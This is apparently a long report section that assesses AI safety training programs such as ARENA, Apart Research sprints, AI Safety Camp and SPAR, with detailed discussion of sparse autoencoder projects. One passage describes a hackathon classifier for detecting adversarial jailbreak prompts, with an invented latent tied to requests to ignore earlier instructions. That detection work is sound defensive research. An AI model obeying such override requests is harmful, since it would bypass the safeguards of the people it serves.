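ARENA participants are new to interpretability, but most have technical experience. Ten of the 33 participants in ARENA 4.0 had more than four years of experience as software engineers. By 8.0, academics had replaced many of the engineers. Twelve of the 26 participants held or were studying for a doctorate, in subjects that included epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics, and only four had worked as software engineers for more than a year. Some participants aren't new to AI safety either. ARENA counted eight alignment researchers among the 28 participants in 5.0, and eight people in 8.0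 came from AI safety work or a fellowship. There are exceptions, such as an 18-year-old student in 6.0, but ARENA says it isn't a true entry-level program.

Participants also get much more help than someone who works through the notebooks at home. They work in the offices of the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), which several safety organisations and fellowships share. On a typical day, they hear a lecture and then do the exercises in pairs. An algorithm uses their daily feedback to match them with partners they work well with, and they can call a teaching assistant with a command in the course's chat group. McDougall himself has taught or spoken at every course since 5.0. So even if the course works very well, we can't infer much about how a beginner would do alone with the same exercises.

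### Ratings before and after

From ARENA 5.0 on, participants rated their own skills before the first day and again on the last, on a scale from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert). They rated their skill in whole fields, such as mechanistic interpretability, and at specific tasks, such as identifying a circuit. In ARENA 4.0, participants rated their skills only at the end, on a 7-point scale. Their average for three interpretability tasks was 5.64, but there is no starting rating to measure progress against.

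| Course | Interpretability overall | Identifying circuits | Estimated weeks to learn the material alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 3.4 to 6.1 | 4.0 to 8.0 | 3.1 |
| 6.0 | 3.7 to 6.1 | 4.2 to 7.9 | 3.5 |
| 7.0 | 3.7 to 7.0 | 4.2 to 8.7 | 3.2 |
| 8.0 | 3.7 to 6.4 | 4.3 to 7.9 | 2.4 |

Confidence in the specific task rose more than confidence in the field in every cohort. This makes sense because participants had just practised the task, while the broader question also covered material they hadn't reached. In 8.0, they were even more confident about building a small transformer from scratch, with their average rating rising from 6.6 to 9.2. The typical participant seems to leave feeling able to do what the exercises taught but only moderately competent in the field as a whole. In its reports on 5.0, 6.0 and 7.0, ARENA describes the week as turning beginners into "competent practitioners" who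 can contribute to interpretability research, but an average self-rating of 6 or 7 out of 10 is weak evidence for that claim.

The last column shows how long participants guessed they would have needed to reach the same level in the interpretability material without the course. The guess fell by about a quarter in 8.0, although ARENA had just added material to that week. ARENA notes the drop but offers no reason. Participants may have covered less of the material, or may have expected AI assistants to speed up their work at home, but the survey results aren't enough to tell which.

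### What the ratings leave open

ARENA has not surveyed a comparison group. The people it admits are keen and able, and many would have learned some interpretability in those five weeks anyway, so the before-and-after difference is not all due to the course. The 26 people who were accepted for the last four courses but couldn't attend at the time, usually for personal reasons or because of visas, could serve as a rough comparison group. ARENA could send them the same two surveys to find out how far similar people's ratings rise without the course, though it would have to leave out those who later joined another course.

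Participants' understanding of the scale also changes as they learn. If someone rates herself 4 at the start and 6 at the end, her measured gain is 2 points, but if she should have rated herself 2 at the start, she really gained 4. Underrating herself at the start would make the measured gain too large. Some participants in 6.0 raised the possibility that they had initially overrated themselves, and ARENA warned that its figures might therefore understate their progress.

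At the end of the next two courses, ARENA asked participants how accurate their first ratings had been. Answers in 7.0 split about evenly between too high, too low and about right. In 8.0, most people thought their ratings had been about right, a sizeable minority thought too low, and only two thought too high. If those judgments are correct, the gains in 8.0 are more likely to be slightly overstated than understated. But the judgments are also self-ratings, made by the same people on the same day.

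Little can be concluded from the differences between the 7.0 and 8.0 cohorts. The 7.0 cohort ended with higher ratings in interpretability, reinforcement learning and evaluations, and rated its enjoyment of the course at 9.7, against 8.8 for the 8.0 cohort. It may have learned more, or it may have been a more cheerful group that gave higher marks to everything. Each cohort also had fewer than 30 people, so a few generous or harsh raters can shift an average by several tenths.

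A practical test would be better evidence than a survey. ARENA already tests applicants' coding before admission, so it could give participants a short interpretability task on the first and last days and have someone mark the answers without knowing which day they came from. For SAEs, participants might label five latents and predict which of 20 new sentences activate them.

### How much of this is about sparse autoencoders

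No survey question covers SAEs alone. The course teaches them in the same week as building and training transformers, TransformerLens, induction heads (attention heads that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text), indirect object identification, linear probes, steering and, since 8.0, activation oracles and attribution graphs. The question on circuits is the closest, but a participant can learn to identify a circuit by tracing attention heads, as researchers first did for indirect object identification, and give a much higher rating at the end without having used an SAE.

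Lack of time makes this more likely, because the SAE sets come after the basic ones and some participants in 8.0 got through only about half of the week.

Participants have disagreed about how much time ARENA should give interpretability. In 6.0, eight of 27 found the course too short, and one of the main reasons was that interpretability deserved two weeks rather than one. By the summer of 2026, a participant in 8.0 had asked whether ARENA should give it less weight because priorities in the industry were shifting, but only one person raised this. Interpretability was still the most popular part of 8.0, with nine of 26 votes, down from 15 of 29 in 7.0.

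ARENA's advertising has changed a little too. The call for applications to 7.0 listed superposition among the topics of the interpretability week, but the list for 9.0 has linear probes and "pragmatic interpretability" instead. At most, this shows that ARENA no longer uses superposition to attract applicants. It doesn't show that ARENA has dropped SAEs, because the 7.0 list didn't name them either, although ARENA taught them, and the 9.0 call still mentions superposition as an optional subject.

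### Jobs at the end of the course

ARENA also asks participants about their career plans on the last day. Across the five courses from 4.0 to 8.0, it reported that 22 of the 143 participants had a confirmed full-time position in AI safety. There were four in 4.0, eight in 5.0, four in 6.0, none in 7.0 and six in 8.0.

Many of them already had the offer when they arrived. ARENA reports this for all six in 8.0 and for most of the eight in 5.0, who wanted the course as preparation for the work. That leaves at most 11 people who could have got their job because of the course, and ARENA doesn't say when the four in 4.0 got theirs. By participants' accounts, the course led more directly to some hiring processes, with at least two in 6.0, one in 7.0 and two in 8.0.

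The last day of the course is a bad time to measure job outcomes, because few people find a job during a month of full-time study. In ARENA 8.0, eight participants were applying for AI safety roles and another five planned to. A follow-up a year later would be more informative. In its calls for applicants, ARENA mentions alumni who became MATS or LASR fellows, or engineers at Apollo Research, METR (which measures what AI models can do) and the UK's AI Security Institute, and some who started their own organisations. The calls don't include numbers, so readers can't work out what share of a cohort got that far, or how many of those alumni work on SAEs or on interpretability at all.

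### Capstone projects

In the last week, participants choose a paper related to the course and replicate its results, or extend them if they have time. ARENA also supports original projects if they are small enough to finish. One suggested project is to study another circuit with the method that researchers used on indirect object identification.

A capstone would be a good place for a first SAE project, but ARENA's reports on the courses don't sort capstones by subject or describe their results. Readers therefore can't tell from the reports how many participants used an SAE or whether anyone compared it with a simpler method.

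ARENA reports that it was impressed by the 4.0 capstones and thought many could become publications if participants got feedback, collaborators and encouragement to write them up. It set out to provide more of that support. Since 5.0, however, the capstone week has also included careers talks and meetings with alumni, which take time away from research. The number of participants who named the capstone as their favourite part has fallen with each iteration, from eight of 28 in 5.0 to three of 26 in 8.0. Participants in 6.0, 7.0 and 8.0 also asked for more time to work on it. A week shared with careers events may be too short for a satisfying project, which would explain both findings, but the surveys have no question about this.

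### The exercises outside the course

Anyone can use the exercises for free, so the 154 participants may be a small part of the audience. Other groups run their own courses on ARENA's material, and ARENA has called these courses "ARENA clones" and later "ARENA satellites". People who study the material independently also have a chat group.

After 5.0, ARENA decided that helping these people was a better use of its effort than making small improvements to the London course. It planned recorded lectures, walkthroughs of key exercises and guidebooks for outside teaching assistants. The website it opened in 2026 is also meant for independent learners and outside courses, and ARENA plans to add user accounts and progress trackers. ARENA's reports so far do not include a count of these learners. The trackers could show how many people open the SAE exercises and how many finish them.

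ARBOx, an offshoot of ARENA, is a two-week bootcamp in Oxford held between New Year and the start of the university term. James Lester, president of the Oxford AI Safety Initiative, worked on admissions and evaluation for its second and third rounds. He reports that participants rated their agreement that it helped them develop technical skills in machine learning for AI safety at 9.15 out of 10. Of the 19 people who answered the second round's survey, 14 were happy with the length and five wanted a longer course. These are self-reports about the whole bootcamp, and Lester warns that answers given at the end of a program can mislead. He and his colleagues were following up with participants after six months.

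People who try the material alone often give up, if the London participants are typical. One participant in ARENA 5.0 had started at home and was losing momentum after a week. Another, in ARENA 8.0, thought the course hadn't taught the material much faster than solo study would have, and that its main benefit was the "structure and motivation" to do it at all. This matters particularly for the SAE exercises, which don't make sense until a learner has worked through the transformer and basic interpretability sets. Nobody notices if someone studying alone stops there.

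### Teaching or research sprints

In an online discussion that Lester joined, a critic of ARENA's format proposed replacing its weeks of exercises with week-long research sprints, in which participants would start on real questions and learn the methods as they went. The critic also suspected that fellowships pick ARENA graduates mainly because they have passed a hard selection, and that what they learn afterwards makes little difference.

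The critic noted that some participants had already done safety research before ARENA, so they presumably didn't need teaching. The critic also noted that ARBOx graduates went on to good fellowships after only two weeks of training, which makes it hard to see why ARENA should take two and a half times as long.

ARENA's staff liked the idea of more sprints but didn't want them to replace the course. They considered earlier research experience weak evidence of signalling. They also drew the opposite conclusion from the success of ARBOx, because if people do well after a short structured course, structured courses probably help. And they doubted that sprints would need fewer teaching staff, since beginners working on an open-ended question need at least as much help as those working on an exercise.

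Their main point was that two comparisons matter and both are hard to make. One is between people who attend ARENA and similar people who don't. In unpublished work, the staff found that attending made a difference for applicants on the borderline of admission, but they conceded that this doesn't settle the matter. An applicant who just got in and one who just missed are about equally good at the start, so if the first later wins more fellowships, the course probably contributed. But the selectors also saw ARENA on that person's application, which may have helped regardless of skill. To separate the two effects, someone would have to give both people a research task and mark it without knowing who had attended.

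The other comparison is between four weeks of ARENA and four weeks of sprints. The staff conceded that sprints would probably be more effective for people who already knew ARENA's material, but thought that such a program would struggle to find applicants because so few people get through the material alone. They also said that the field already has many research programs and relatively few that teach skills. The critic accepted that ARENA is better than not attending and said that the real disagreement was over this second comparison.

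Lester sided mostly with ARENA. He thought much of ARBOx's value comes from confidence, motivation and a sense of direction, which people rarely get from studying alone. These benefits probably don't double when a course doubles in length, which would explain how two weeks can achieve so much, without invoking signalling. Participants with more research experience didn't find ARBOx less useful for their technical skills, though he cautioned that too many other differences between participants could explain this. He agreed with the critic that a minority of ARENA's notebooks provide most of the value, and he wanted more short bootcamps for people with little time.

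For SAEs, the case for sprints is stronger than it was in 2024, because ready-made tools and coding assistants leave more of the week for research. But it's unclear which format better teaches beginners to tell a real result from one that only looks tidy. The exercises come with known answers, whereas learners in a sprint have to devise their own checks. That is closer to research, but the checks are easier to skip.

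ARENA has moved somewhat towards mixing coursework with short projects, and participants in 8.0 liked having both the hackathon and the capstone week for self-contained projects. For people who can spare the time, Lester favours taking the full five weeks of ARENA, then doing a few week-long sprints.

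## Apart Research's weekend sprints

ARENA's critic wanted beginners to start on a real question and learn the methods as they went. Apart Research has run events on that principle since 2022, though its sprints last a weekend rather than a week. Anyone can sign up, and every team that finishes hands in a written report. Apart, which has about four full-time staff, then uses the reports to decide whom to support further. ARENA, by contrast, tests people first and leaves research until the last week.

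### An early sprint, before SAEs

From 11 to 13 November 2022, about a year before SAEs became widely known, Apart and Neel Nanda hosted an interpretability hackathon. The announcement, *Join the Interpretability Research Hackathon*, invited everyone, including people who couldn't code. Participants could join online or in London, Aarhus or Tallinn, alone or in teams of up to six. For those without their own idea, Apart offered starter code and a list of small projects, such as reconstructing a model's input from its activations.

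On Friday evening, participants heard a talk by an expert and formed teams. They started work at 7:30 pm Central European Time and had to submit by 2 pm on Sunday, which gave them 42.5 hours, including nights. Most participants probably worked for less than half of that. At Apart's previous hackathon, participants spent an average of 17 hours on their projects, and one won a prize while also attending a retreat that weekend.

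Each team wrote a PDF report summarising its findings and discussing them in the context of AI safety. A panel judged the reports, and participants could win up to $1,000. Apart Research's itch.io page for the event, *The Interpretability Hackathon*, lists 25 entries. The schedule left four hours between the deadline and the award ceremony, so a judge who read every report would have had less than ten minutes for each. Apart Research later allowed more time, and at one sprint reviewers had from early Monday morning until Wednesday afternoon.

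Participants in 2022 mostly studied a model's built-in components, such as neurons and attention heads. In one entry, Alex Foote investigated neurons by pruning the texts that activated them and searching among close variants. People can test the label of an SAE latent in much the same way today. But because many neurons are polysemantic, even a 2022 participant who used a sound method might not find a simple description. Foote later wrote two interpretability papers with the help of Apart's fellowship, according to a testimonial in Apart Research's *From Idea to Impact*.

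These early events were small. Apart Research counted 34 participants and 11 projects at its next sprint, in December 2022.

The format has changed little since then. Apart Research's *Apart Sprints* still offers starter code and lets people join partway through, and experts answer questions on Discord. Not every sprint is open to all. In September 2025, Apart helped run an interpretability hackathon for ARENA 6.0 participants and other members of their London offices. ARENA (2025) scheduled it from noon to 6 pm on both days of a weekend and provided optional starter notebooks.

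### What Goodfire supplied

The sprint most closely tied to SAEs was "Reprogramming AI Models", held from 22 to 24 November 2024. Apart ran it with Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools. Local groups, including one at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, hosted participants. The EPFL announcement, *Reprogramming AI Models Hackathon@EPFL*, advertised mentors, free access to models and prizes of up to $2,000 to anyone interested in AI or "just curious about it".

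The Groningen group AISIG described three kinds of project in *Reprogramming AI Models Hackathon*. Participants could study a model's features and the effects of changing them, write tools for finding and testing features, or build dashboards. The experts it named were Nanda and Tom McGrath, who had led Goodfire's SAE research.

Apart counts participants across all its events, so its totals don't show how many came to this one. For comparison, a sprint with METR drew over 100 people, and Apart has offered other organisations sprints with more than 200 participants.

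Goodfire had already trained an SAE and labelled its latents, and participants could call it from their own code through a software kit (SDK), so they didn't have to train or load one themselves. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* describes the version Goodfire released two months earlier, for the 8-billion-parameter model in Meta's open Llama 3 family. That SAE reads the residual stream at layer 19 and was trained on activations from a collection of a million real chatbot conversations, because Goodfire had found that SAEs trained on web text worked less well for chat.

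Goodfire used Claude to label each latent, showing it texts that activated the latent weakly, moderately and strongly and asking what they had in common. To check a label, Goodfire asked a language model to use it to tell a text that activates the latent from one that doesn't. A harder version tested whether the label could distinguish the latent from others with similar labels. In each of ten rounds, the model had to pick the one text out of four that belonged to the latent, so random guessing would be right a quarter of the time.

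Goodfire warned that the latents with the most influence on the model often had poor labels. Many of these latents fire on punctuation or on the markers that separate the turns of a chat. Claude tended to label them by the token, although the important part was the information about the conversation that the model had stored at that token.

Users of Goodfire's interface could search the labels or ask which latents had contributed most to a word in the model's answer. Goodfire took the chosen token's score and subtracted the average score of all tokens, which excludes latents that raise every token's score equally. It then computed how much this difference would change if each latent rose slightly, added up the effects over all positions in the text, and listed the latents with the largest totals. Unlike the direct-effect formula in ARENA's exercises, this calculation includes a latent's effects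 through later layers, but it's accurate only for small changes.

Users could also steer the model by changing a latent's activation. To keep the SAE's imperfect reconstruction from damaging the output, Goodfire added the reconstruction error back in. If x is the original activation vector and a user changes one latent with direction d from activation f to f_new, the model continues with

x_new = x + (f_new − f) d

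Raising a latent from 2 to 5 therefore adds three times its direction and leaves everything else unchanged. Goodfire let users set a latent to any value between the highest activation it had recorded for that latent and the negative of that number. A ReLU encoder can't produce a negative activation, but setting one lets a user push the model away from a behaviour instead of just removing the latent's contribution.

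Steering was less predictable than the formula suggests. Some latents changed the model's output reliably, while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. Goodfire guessed that the model builds up some features over several layers, so an SAE at one layer captures only part of them. Goodfire also often found several latents that fired on much the same text. The L1 penalty is the same for two latents at strength 1/2 as for one at strength 1, so it doesn't discourage such duplicates. A user could usually encourage a behaviour by strengthening one of these latents, but often had to turn down several to suppress it.

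Two days before the hackathon, Goodfire published *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, which recommends adding steering to a carefully written prompt when rewording no longer helps. Participants could go from an idea to a first result within hours, but they had to accept Goodfire's choice of layer, SAE and labels.

### Telling attacks from safe prompts

One hackathon team asked whether latents could help a classifier distinguish safe prompts from adversarial ones, which people write to get harmful output from a model. According to *Apart Hackathon* (2024), the team obtained the latent activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model through Goodfire's SDK. It also wanted to learn about the attacks by interpreting the trained classifier.

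To build such a classifier, a team runs prompts that it has already labelled through the model, records each latent's activation, and fits a rule that predicts the label. A common choice is logistic regression, which computes the probability that a prompt is an attack as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · f + b))

where f is the list of latent activations for the prompt, w holds one learned weight per latent, and b is a constant. In an invented example, one latent responds to requests to ignore earlier instructions and has a weight of 1.5, another responds to questions about cooking and has a weight of −1, and b is −2. A prompt that activates only the first latent, at 3, gets a total of 2.5 and a probability of 92%. A recipe question that activates only the second, at 2, gets a total of −4 and a probability of 2%.

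A linear probe can use the same formula with the model's raw activation vector in place of f, but the numbers in that vector mean little on their own. Each weight in the example applies to a labeled latent, so an auditor could look up which latents led the classifier to flag a prompt. The team had this kind of use in mind when it suggested that SAE activations could make automated safety audits possible.

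The team reports that its classifier worked. It also stresses that it did everything in two days and that the result needs further validation.

Further validation would have to rule out several less interesting explanations for the success. Attack prompts can often be very long, tell elaborate stories or contain strange formatting, so a classifier that had learned only to spot odd formatting would score well. A team can check for this by leaving one kind of attack out of training and testing on it afterwards, and by including harmless prompts that are just as long and strange.

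Coincidence is another danger, because an SAE has so many latents. Suppose 10,000 latents each fire at random on half of all prompts, and a team has five attacks and five safe prompts. About ten of the latents will fire on all five attacks and none of the safe prompts. With hundreds of prompts, such perfect matches practically disappear, but weaker ones remain, so a fair score requires prompts that the classifier hasn't seen in training.

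Goodfire's safety policy also made this project in particular harder. Before releasing Ember, the successor to the tools used at the hackathon, Goodfire removed latents associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour. It had also filtered the September preview, so participants in November presumably worked with a reduced set too. The removed latents are the first ones a person would check to recognise a harmful request. Without them, a classifier has to rely on indirect signs, and interpreting its weights could miss the main reason a prompt is dangerous. Safety researchers could ask Goodfire for access to the filtered latents, but participants had little time to do so in a weekend.

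A classifier like this also needs to be compared with a simpler method, such as a probe on raw activations. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread called such a probe a strong baseline for detecting prompts about bioweapons. People around Apart were already familiar with probes. LessWrong's *Apart Research* page, which lists posts by and about the organisation, includes a June 2024 post on analysing adversarial attacks with linear probing.

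### Hallucinations about diseases

Another team wanted to detect and reduce hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) in medical answers from Llama 3.1 8B. It gave the model multiple-choice questions, each with a student's answer, and asked whether the student was right. When the model lacks the relevant knowledge, it tends to agree or disagree anyway and give a made-up justification.

The team collected the most active latents for 1,623 training questions, half of which had led to hallucinations. It trained four kinds of classifier on these latents, including logistic regression and a decision tree, which sorts questions by a short series of tests on individual latents. Of 406 test questions, each classified about 60% correctly.

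Guessing would have scored about 50% if half of the test questions had also led to hallucinations. The standard error for a test of this size is about 2.4 points, so the latents probably carried some information about whether the model would hallucinate. But a detector that is wrong on four questions in ten would be little help to a doctor, and the team called the accuracy insufficient.

The decision tree identified a latent with a promising label, "The model should not recommend technological or medical interventions". It was active mainly on questions that the model could answer. The team reasoned that the model has to recognise a disease before its training against giving medical advice can take effect, so an inactive latent could indicate that the model doesn't know the disease. That is plausible, but the questions the model could answer may also have differed from the rest in some other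 way. If more of them were about treatment, for example, the latent would show the same pattern.

The team steered the latent to test whether it influenced hallucinations, but this seemed only to make them more frequent. They got better results with a latent labelled "Medical imaging techniques and procedures", although it has no obvious connection with knowing one's limits. At a steering strength of about 0.2, the hallucination rate fell by 6% from a baseline of 26%. At some lower strengths, it rose to as much as 75%.

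The team doesn't specify whether the 6% is in percentage points, which would lower the rate to 20%, or a share of the baseline, which would lower it to just over 24%. Either way, the team chose the best strength after seeing results for a whole range, so some of the improvement may be luck. A fairer test would fix the strength at 0.2 in advance and use new questions. It would also include a prompt telling the model to admit when it doesn't know, since Goodfire recommended steering for cases where prompting falls short.

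A second experiment built on a paper that Ferrando and colleagues had published that same month. They had found latents in a small Gemma model that fired almost exclusively when the model was asked about things it didn't know. To look for similar latents in Llama, the team took diseases from a public database and asked the model two questions about each. GPT-4o graded the answers. The team counted a disease as known if both answers were acceptable and unknown if neither was, and dropped the rest. This left 1,170 known diseases and 1,385 unknown ones. For each group, the team then counted how often each latent was among the 100 most active.

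No latent separated the groups as cleanly as in the Gemma study. Some were active more often for unknown diseases, such as one labelled "The assistant needs clarification", and the pattern was clearest for diseases the team had made up. The team suspected that an 8-billion-parameter model has only partial information about many real diseases, so two questions aren't enough to sort them into known and unknown. It also noted that Ferrando and colleagues had searched several layers with the free Gemma Scope SAEs, while Goodfire offered only layer 19, so the team couldn't check whether other layers had a better latent.

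It concluded that promising research methods are hard to carry over to ready-made tools. ARENA's exercises could hardly have taught this, because they come with known answers.

### Entries that used SAEs less

In March 2025 another team used SAE latents and posts from the social network Bluesky to build a classifier for financial content. The team emphasised that the classifier was simple to train and easy to understand. Goodfire had already demonstrated the approach with a decision tree that classified the sentiment of financial text using three latents, labelled "partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion". The tree was right 75% of the time. Such a tree is attractive to beginners because it fits on one slide, but they will misunderstand it if the labels are inaccurate.

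Another March 2025 entry used Ember to study gender bias in screening job applications. The team gave a language model résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. When it was unclear whether the applicant's skills matched the job, the model responded more favourably to male names, a difference the team found statistically significant. The entry's summary describes an analysis of the model's output scores, which anyone can get from an open model without an SAE. Counting every project that used Goodfire's tools would therefore overstate how much SAE research the sprints produced.

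A toolmaker's involvement probably also affects what participants study. A team at an event built around SAEs will naturally look for something SAEs can do, and has little reason to check whether it needed them. Participants did get expert help and free access to Goodfire's tools. Goodfire could learn from seeing many newcomers use its product at once, and Apart Research lists "putting Goodfire's interpretability tools to the test" among the services it has provided to partners.

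### From a weekend to a paper

Teams whose reports stand out can continue with Apart. They first spend four to six weeks in the Studio turning their idea into a research proposal, then four to six months in the Fellowship turning the proposal into a conference paper. Completing both without a break would take roughly five to seven and a half months, not counting peer review, so participants in the Goodfire hackathon could finish between late April and early July 2025 at the earliest.

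Apart introduced the Studio in late 2024, so they were among the first able to use it. By November 2025, the Studio had supported 45 hackathon participants. Apart says openly that few people continue, and describes its programs as having a wide entry and a narrow exit. It argues that those who stop after a sprint still leave with research experience and a report they can show others.

A team that continued with Goodfire's SAE would also have had to adapt to changes in the tools. Balsam, McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, released SAEs that people could run without Goodfire's service. They assessed steering by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how well a steered model adopted behaviours such as talking like a pirate, a very different task from getting medical facts right. By February 2026, Goodfire had deprecated its demonstration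 interface and its API, the online service that participants' code relied on. Anyone repeating a hackathon project now has to rewrite that code for the open SAEs, which may differ from the ones the team used.

The medical team published its results as a long blog post, with guidance from Jason Schreiber, Apart's co-director. When Apart presents its best research, it mentions no paper that grew out of an SAE entry. It gives most space to DarkBench and a critique of Meta's cybersecurity tests. DarkBench tests chatbots for manipulative behaviour and earned an oral presentation at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. The closest match to SAE work is a paper by one of Apart's teams that a 2025 workshop on mechanistic interpretability selected as a spotlight, but Apart doesn't specify the method.

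Apart's totals cover every subject it works on, and it compiled them itself. It published the November 2025 figures in an appeal for donations. An earlier set appears in *From Idea to Impact*:

| | Earlier count | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 3,000 | Over 5,000 |
| Sprints | 42 | 45 |
| Reports submitted | 485 | 485 |
| Publications | 22 | 22, all peer-reviewed |

Apart probably hadn't updated the number of reports, since it stayed the same while the number of participants rose by some 2,000. The earlier figures are safer to compare, and they give about one report for every six participants. If teams averaged three people, as in December 2022, only around half of the participants submitted anything.

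Fewer than one sprint report in 20 led to a peer-reviewed paper, even if all 22 papers started as sprint reports. The share may be lower, because some of the fellowship's papers may not have started at a sprint. But some recent projects were still under review, and participants can benefit from a sprint without publishing. Apart also counts 105 fellows and 30 people placed at more than 20 organisations. It expects that it missed some career changes among participants at local sites, whom it used to track only loosely.

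An unknown and probably shrinking share of this work involves SAEs. Apart's largest sprint so far, held in November 2025 with over 1,000 participants, was on defensive technology. The other sprints it listed between October 2025 and April 2026 covered forecasting, manipulation, governance, AI control (ways of keeping an untrusted model from doing harm) and biology. None of these sprints was about interpretability, though participants may have used SAEs at some of them.

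## Part-time team projects at AI Safety Camp and SPAR

Everyone who joins a project at AI Safety Camp or SPAR gets about three months to work on it part time, whereas Apart gives months of further work only to the few teams it selects after a sprint. Camp team members commit to at least 10 hours a week, which over 13 weeks comes to at least 130 hours, or a little more than three weeks of full-time work. SPAR mentees work 5 to 20 hours a week, or 65 to 260 hours over the same period.

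Four project lists from 2023 to 2026 contain 218 projects, and only eight name SAEs. Several of the eight left little more than a title or a short summary.

### Who proposes and who chooses

AI Safety Camp invites people with an idea and some research experience to propose and lead a project, and the organisers help them turn the idea into a plan. The camp then opens applications, and each lead picks a team from that project's applicants. Teams usually have three to five people, including the lead. They work online and meet every week. Applicants can apply to as many projects as they like but can join only one team. The camp says that people who were allowed to join two usually ran out of time and dropped out of one.

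At SPAR, mentors propose the projects and decide how many mentees to take and whom. SPAR looks for mentors with about as much research experience as a late-stage doctoral student or a MATS scholar. Mentors can commit two to ten hours a week. Mentees don't need research experience, although many technical projects require programming and machine learning. According to SPAR's earlier website, teams write a midterm report and a final report. Each round ends with a Demo Day, where teams present their work to AI safety organisations.

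The camp's leads are often less experienced than SPAR's mentors are supposed to be. One of the camp's organisers wrote, in a reply to Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which the camp had commissioned, that the camp sets a much lower bar for its leads than MATS does for its mentors. That lets it run many more projects, but some leads are learning on the job along with their teams.

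Getting into SPAR is hard, and the odds vary widely between projects. In fall 2025, the most popular project drew 249 applications and the least popular drew five. SPAR's *Advice for applying* puts the chance of getting into at least one project at 13% for people who applied to one or two, 20% for three to five, and 33% for six to ten. Each additional application seems to have helped less, though. If the chances were independent, 33% over eight applications would mean about 5% for each, while 13% over one or two would mean about 9%. People who sent few applications may have picked projects that suited them better.

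SPAR also warns that well-known mentors attract the most applicants, so a beginner who hopes to study SAEs under a prominent researcher probably has worse odds than these. SPAR advises technical applicants to complete ARENA's exercises first and to replicate a paper.

### Growth and the share of SAE projects

SPAR grew out of student groups at Stanford, Berkeley and Georgia Tech. In spring 2023, the Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students brought together 12 researchers and 38 participants for about a dozen projects (BASIS, 2023). By summer 2024, a small team outside the universities had taken over the program and opened it to non-students (SPAR, 2024).

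SPAR then grew quickly. It offered 46 projects in spring 2025. For the fall, SPAR (2025) announced over 80 and expected to accept more than 200 mentees. Covarrubias and Topaz (2025), in *SPAR Spring 2026*, advertised over 130 for the round from 16 February to 16 May 2026. SPAR said this was about 50% more than in the previous round and that it had not changed its bar for mentors. Some of the growth came from other fields, with more than 30 policy projects in fall 2025 and the first biosecurity projects in 2026. The organisers expected no further round until fall 2026.

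AI Safety Camp has stayed about the same size since 2024, when it had 130 participants on 26 projects and its organisers warned that it might close for lack of money. It reported on 27 projects in 2025, and its *11th edition* offered another 27 for January to April 2026. In its funding request, the camp offered to host 25 projects without a third organiser and 35 with one, so its size depends partly on donations.

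| Project list | Projects | Projects that name SAEs | Share | What the list contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR, spring 2023 | 11 | 0 | 0% | Titles |
| AI Safety Camp, January to April 2025 | 27 | 2 | 7% | Titles and summaries of results |
| SPAR, spring 2025 | 43 | 2 | 5% | Titles |
| SPAR, spring 2026 | 137 | 4 | 3% | Titles and summaries of plans |

The 2023 projects started before the papers that made SAEs widely known came out, but one of them, on disentangling the representations of sparse features, addressed the same problem as SAEs.

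The drop at SPAR from 5% to 3% is probably an underestimate. SPAR (2025) lists only titles for spring 2025, and a project called "Various mechanistic interpretability projects" could easily have used SAEs. SPAR's 2026 list includes a summary of every project, so mentions of SAEs are easier to find. None of the 137 titles contains the term, although one mentions crosscoders, a kind of SAE that reads several layers or models at once with a shared set of latents. The counts are so small that one more SAE project in either round would noticeably change the comparison.

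SAE projects make up a larger share of the interpretability projects. Nineteen of the 137 projects are tagged "mechanistic interpretability", including all four SAE projects. Another four propose to use probes. The way projects use SAEs may also be changing. At least one of SPAR's two SAE projects in spring 2025 tried to improve the method. In 2026, two of the four use SAEs or similar tools to produce circuits for AI agents to read.

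### What an SAE fails to reconstruct

The best documented SAE project at the camp came from a seven-person team called Towards Ambitious Mechanistic Interpretability II. According to AI Safety Camp (2025), the team wanted to know what role an SAE's errors play in a model. The error is the part of an activation vector that the reconstruction misses:

e = x − x̂

Someone who builds a circuit from latents either omits the error e or adds it at each layer as a node that nobody can interpret. This would do little harm if the errors were random noise, but if the model uses them, the circuit leaves out part of the computation.

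The team used Gemma 2 and the free Gemma Scope SAEs, so it didn't have to train anything at first. It studied subject-verb agreement across a relative clause. After "The keys that the man holds", for example, the model should continue with "are", because the subject is "keys", even though "man" is closer. Performance on the task collapsed when the team removed the residual-stream error nodes from its circuit, but recovered fully when the team then restored a narrow group of latents in the late-middle layers.

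Suppose a latent in one of those layers tracks plural subjects and normally has an activation of 6. If removing the errors in earlier layers lowers it to zero, the model loses information it needs and may choose "is". Setting the latent back to 6 corrects the answer without restoring any of the errors. In this example, the errors matter because later layers turn them into something an SAE can capture.

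The team favors cross-layer superposition as the explanation, meaning that the model spreads a feature over several layers. An SAE on one layer then receives only a fragment of the feature and may leave that fragment in the error. Goodfire had guessed at something similar to explain why some latents were poor at steering.

The rescue is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because latents in the late-middle layers may already carry the answer, and restoring them would then repair almost any earlier damage. A control experiment could lower performance another way, such as by removing a few earlier attention heads, and then restore the same latents. If performance recovered equally well, the original result would show where the answer passes through the model but very little about what the errors contain.

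To test its explanation more directly, the team tried to train an acausal crosscoder, which can use later layers to reconstruct earlier ones, on several layers at once. It got stuck at the training stage and ended by proposing a minimal experiment to check the hypothesis.

The team also tested whether the errors contain features derived from simpler ones by logical rules. If a model has separate directions for French text, for legal text and for text that is both, an SAE might learn the first two and leave the third in its error. The team trained linear probes on the errors to look for such features, but the results were inconclusive.

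Such probes are hard to interpret even when they succeed. The errors can also contain traces of the simple features, because the SAE doesn't reconstruct those perfectly. If a is 1 for French text, b is 1 for legal text, and each is 0 otherwise, a linear probe can detect French legal text by checking whether a + b is above 1.5, without a separate direction for the combination. "French or legal but not both" would be a better test case, because no linear rule can compute it from a and b.

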